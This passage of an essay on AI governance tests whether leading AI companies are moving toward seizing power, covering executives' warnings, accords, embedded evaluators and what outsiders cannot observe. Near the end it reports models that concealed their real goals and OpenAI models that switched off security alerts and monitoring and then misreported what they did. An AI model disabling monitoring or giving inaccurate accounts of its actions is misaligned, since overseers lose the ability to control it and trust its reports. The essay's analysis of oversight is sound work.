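The government that received the system must also be judged. Suppose the country has 50 million people, about 0.6% of humanity, and its voters chose the government to run the country under a constitution. If ministers keep the ability to overrule everyone abroad, they have seized power over the other 99.4%. They have also seized power at home if their own courts can no longer stop them.

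*Liberty by Design*, a book-length plan for governing AI, adds that people should assume they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should design institutions that could survive one. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues similarly that America has survived because of its checks and balances, not the quality of its presidents. Its author wrote the essay after a discussion with Sam Altman, but did not claim to speak for him or OpenAI. Tarn could have followed this advice by giving the courts, the opposition and foreign governments some control at the same time. Even so, it did better than Merrow or Lindgren, because it gave up its own control and didn't try to choose what everyone else should want.

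The consortium has seized no power over its members as long as their vetoes work. The members could test the vetoes with drills in which one state switches the system off without warning and the others confirm that it stopped. A member that has never tried its switch has only the engineers' word that it works. Some of the twelve governments may also be dictatorships, in which case their citizens have not agreed to the arrangement.

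The table does not show what the consortium can do to everybody else. If the twelve states can use the system only on their own territory, and outsiders can check this, outsiders keep their independence. If the states can also overrule outsiders, and built the system knowing this, they have jointly seized power. Each member's veto then protects outsiders only when that member sides with them.

### What the leading companies say they want

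None of the five leading American AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) can yet impose any decision it likes on the world, because they all depend on suppliers, courts and governments that could stop them. So none of them has seized power in this sense. The tests can still show whether a company is moving towards that kind of power and what it is doing to avoid it.

The heads of AI companies have become unusually frank about the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, counted AI companies among the possible sources of dangerous power. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thought it could be only a year or two away. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes a later passage warning that the AI tools democracies need against autocracies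 could "be turned inward to create tyranny". After writing this, Amodei could hardly claim to be surprised if Anthropic ended up with enormous power. But a developer that describes the danger openly gives governments more time to act than one that hides it.

Altman gave a similar warning on 14 September, according to Revell's *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Fox Business, 2026). Besides losing control of AI, he feared that power would become too concentrated. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes him as saying that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". His examples included a laboratory or a country with too much power, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026).

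A month later Altman described three possible endings to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The second was a merger of the main laboratories, which he named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, one company's self-improving AI gives that company enough power to "melt" everyone else's GPUs. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* says that he called this ending terrible and seemed to prefer the agency. He named the third ending after Yudkowsky, whose example of a pivotal act was burning GPUs.

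Altman also told his staff that OpenAI should not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). His position is consistent, since he can oppose rule by one company and still want his own to be ahead if the agency is never created. But if every rival reasons the same way, the agency becomes less likely.

Meta's Alexandr Wang wants AI to give all humans "greater agency and empowerment", Common Dreams reports, and he thinks the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to achieve this. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Hassabis both supported Amodei's call in September to slow AI development, according to Savage Minds' *AI as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*. Supporting a slowdown doesn't commit either man to how he would use a decisive advantage, so it is little help in applying the first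 test.

Such statements deserve some suspicion. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". Warning about a rival's future power can also help a company attract customers or win over regulators. The statements are still useful because outsiders can hold the companies to them. If OpenAI disabled its rivals' chips, Altman would have to explain why he had called such an outcome terrible.

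### Who could stop them

Within each company, very few people can stop a project. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls xAI. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. These last two arrangements could restrain a chief executive, although Sam Altman was back within a week after OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. None of these companies gives the general public a representative.

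Outside the companies, the American government has by far the most power to stop them, but at first it showed little wish to. Savage Minds reports that Donald Trump called the September warnings a "hoax" and told people not to kill "the Golden Goose". Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes an earlier Trump plan that accepted some regulation but would have overridden any state AI laws, removing up to fifty other authorities that might act.

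On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so on the second test it adds almost nothing to the government's existing powers. Its main value may be on the third test, if the auditors are independent. Their independence depends on who chooses and pays them, what they may see and whether they may publish unfavourable findings.

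Congress could do much more. Common Dreams quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If Hinton is right, the companies pass the second test today but might fail it by the end of 2027 without breaking any law.

A government that has the power to stop a company can also use that power to make the company serve it. In February 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the limits it had placed on military uses of its AI. Tegmark responded that people's basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", according to the Future of Life Institute, and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. The dispute showed that Anthropic was still answerable to somebody, but citizens who feared their own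 government might have preferred the company to win.

### Who can inspect them

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each laboratory with full access. He also wanted the companies to set up a common standards body and governments to reach an international agreement that included China. Infobae reported two days later that Anthropic had committed in writing to the first of these steps and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. Altman added that companies could begin without a new law or an exemption from competition law.

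Embedding evaluators at AI companies would be a real improvement. Altman admitted that the companies' older safety policies focused on releasing finished models and missed what happens during development. An inspector who saw only finished products would have missed Halden's entire rise. Before any training run that it expects to make its models much more capable, OpenAI now writes an explicit argument that the run will be safe. Outsiders would learn more if embedded evaluators could read these arguments and publish their objections.

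But Anthropic and OpenAI made these pledges themselves and could withdraw them. An evaluator who finds that a company is about to gain a decisive advantage also needs to be able to tell someone outside the company. If the contract allows reports only to the chief executive, the evaluator is more like a consultant than an inspector. Evaluators who can report directly to several governments would help with the second test as well as the third.

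OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch the standards body around the turn of the year. Huxiu reports that they still disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Infobae reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported slowing down on the condition that no small group of organisations controls the process and that many countries are represented. A body run by three of the companies it judges would not meet that condition.

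Official inspectors already have some access. According to The Western Journal, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had invented fake online identities and used them in attempted hacks. It is useful that a government body found this and was free to publish it.

### Whether they have asked anyone

All five companies do badly on this test. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, according to *The New Atlantis*. Ten years later, no such election has taken place. Amodei told CBS in September that it had always been strange for private companies to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments, according to Infobae. That would give a voice to far more people than Anthropic's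 board does, but not to anyone outside those democracies.

The companies might answer that no law requires them to ask permission and that nobody asked permission to build the internet. That answer is reasonable for the products they sell now, but weaker for systems that their leaders expect to transform or endanger the world. By those leaders' estimates, little time is left to ask.

The leading AI developers could still lose their leads, because none of them can make its own chips, electricity and weapons, and rivals are close behind. Some would spread control further by publishing models' weights so that anybody can run them. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) describes a letter asking politicians not to restrict such models. Meta and OpenAI signed it, Google signed a day after the early signatories, and Anthropic did not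 sign. OpenAI keeps its own leading models closed, so it mostly supports openness for other developers' models. Anthropic argues that more capable models need stronger safeguards, which is a fair concern because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Publishing an older model would also do little to reduce a developer's lead if that lead depends on a newer model.

Huxiu reports that on 19 October Anthropic promised to write a policy on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, because automated research may improve AI faster than people can learn to govern it. That gives Anthropic twelve and a half weeks, at least twice as long as Halden's climb.

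### What outsiders cannot observe

The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle these tests. Outsiders can't see how far a company's unreleased systems are ahead of the ones it sells. They can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't tell from that whether the company is using it to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

They also cannot see whether an AI has a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers have already built models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. Finding such a loyalty could require access to the model, its training data and its training code. An auditor who can only ask the model questions would probably miss it.

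Even the companies don't always know what their systems are doing. OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October in which GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring while helping to repair other systems. Huxiu reports that the models then described their actions inaccurately, and that nobody has yet explained why. It may have been a simple mistake, but an embedded evaluator relies on the same alerts and records as the company's own staff, so both can be misled.

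Intentions are the hardest thing to observe. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows what their directors would do in the sixth week of a climb like Halden's, and the directors may not know either. Companies also have good reasons to keep some secrets, since a published security plan would help thieves. But companies could still show their most sensitive evidence to inspectors from several governments that don't trust one another. Those inspectors would be unlikely to cover for the company or for each other.
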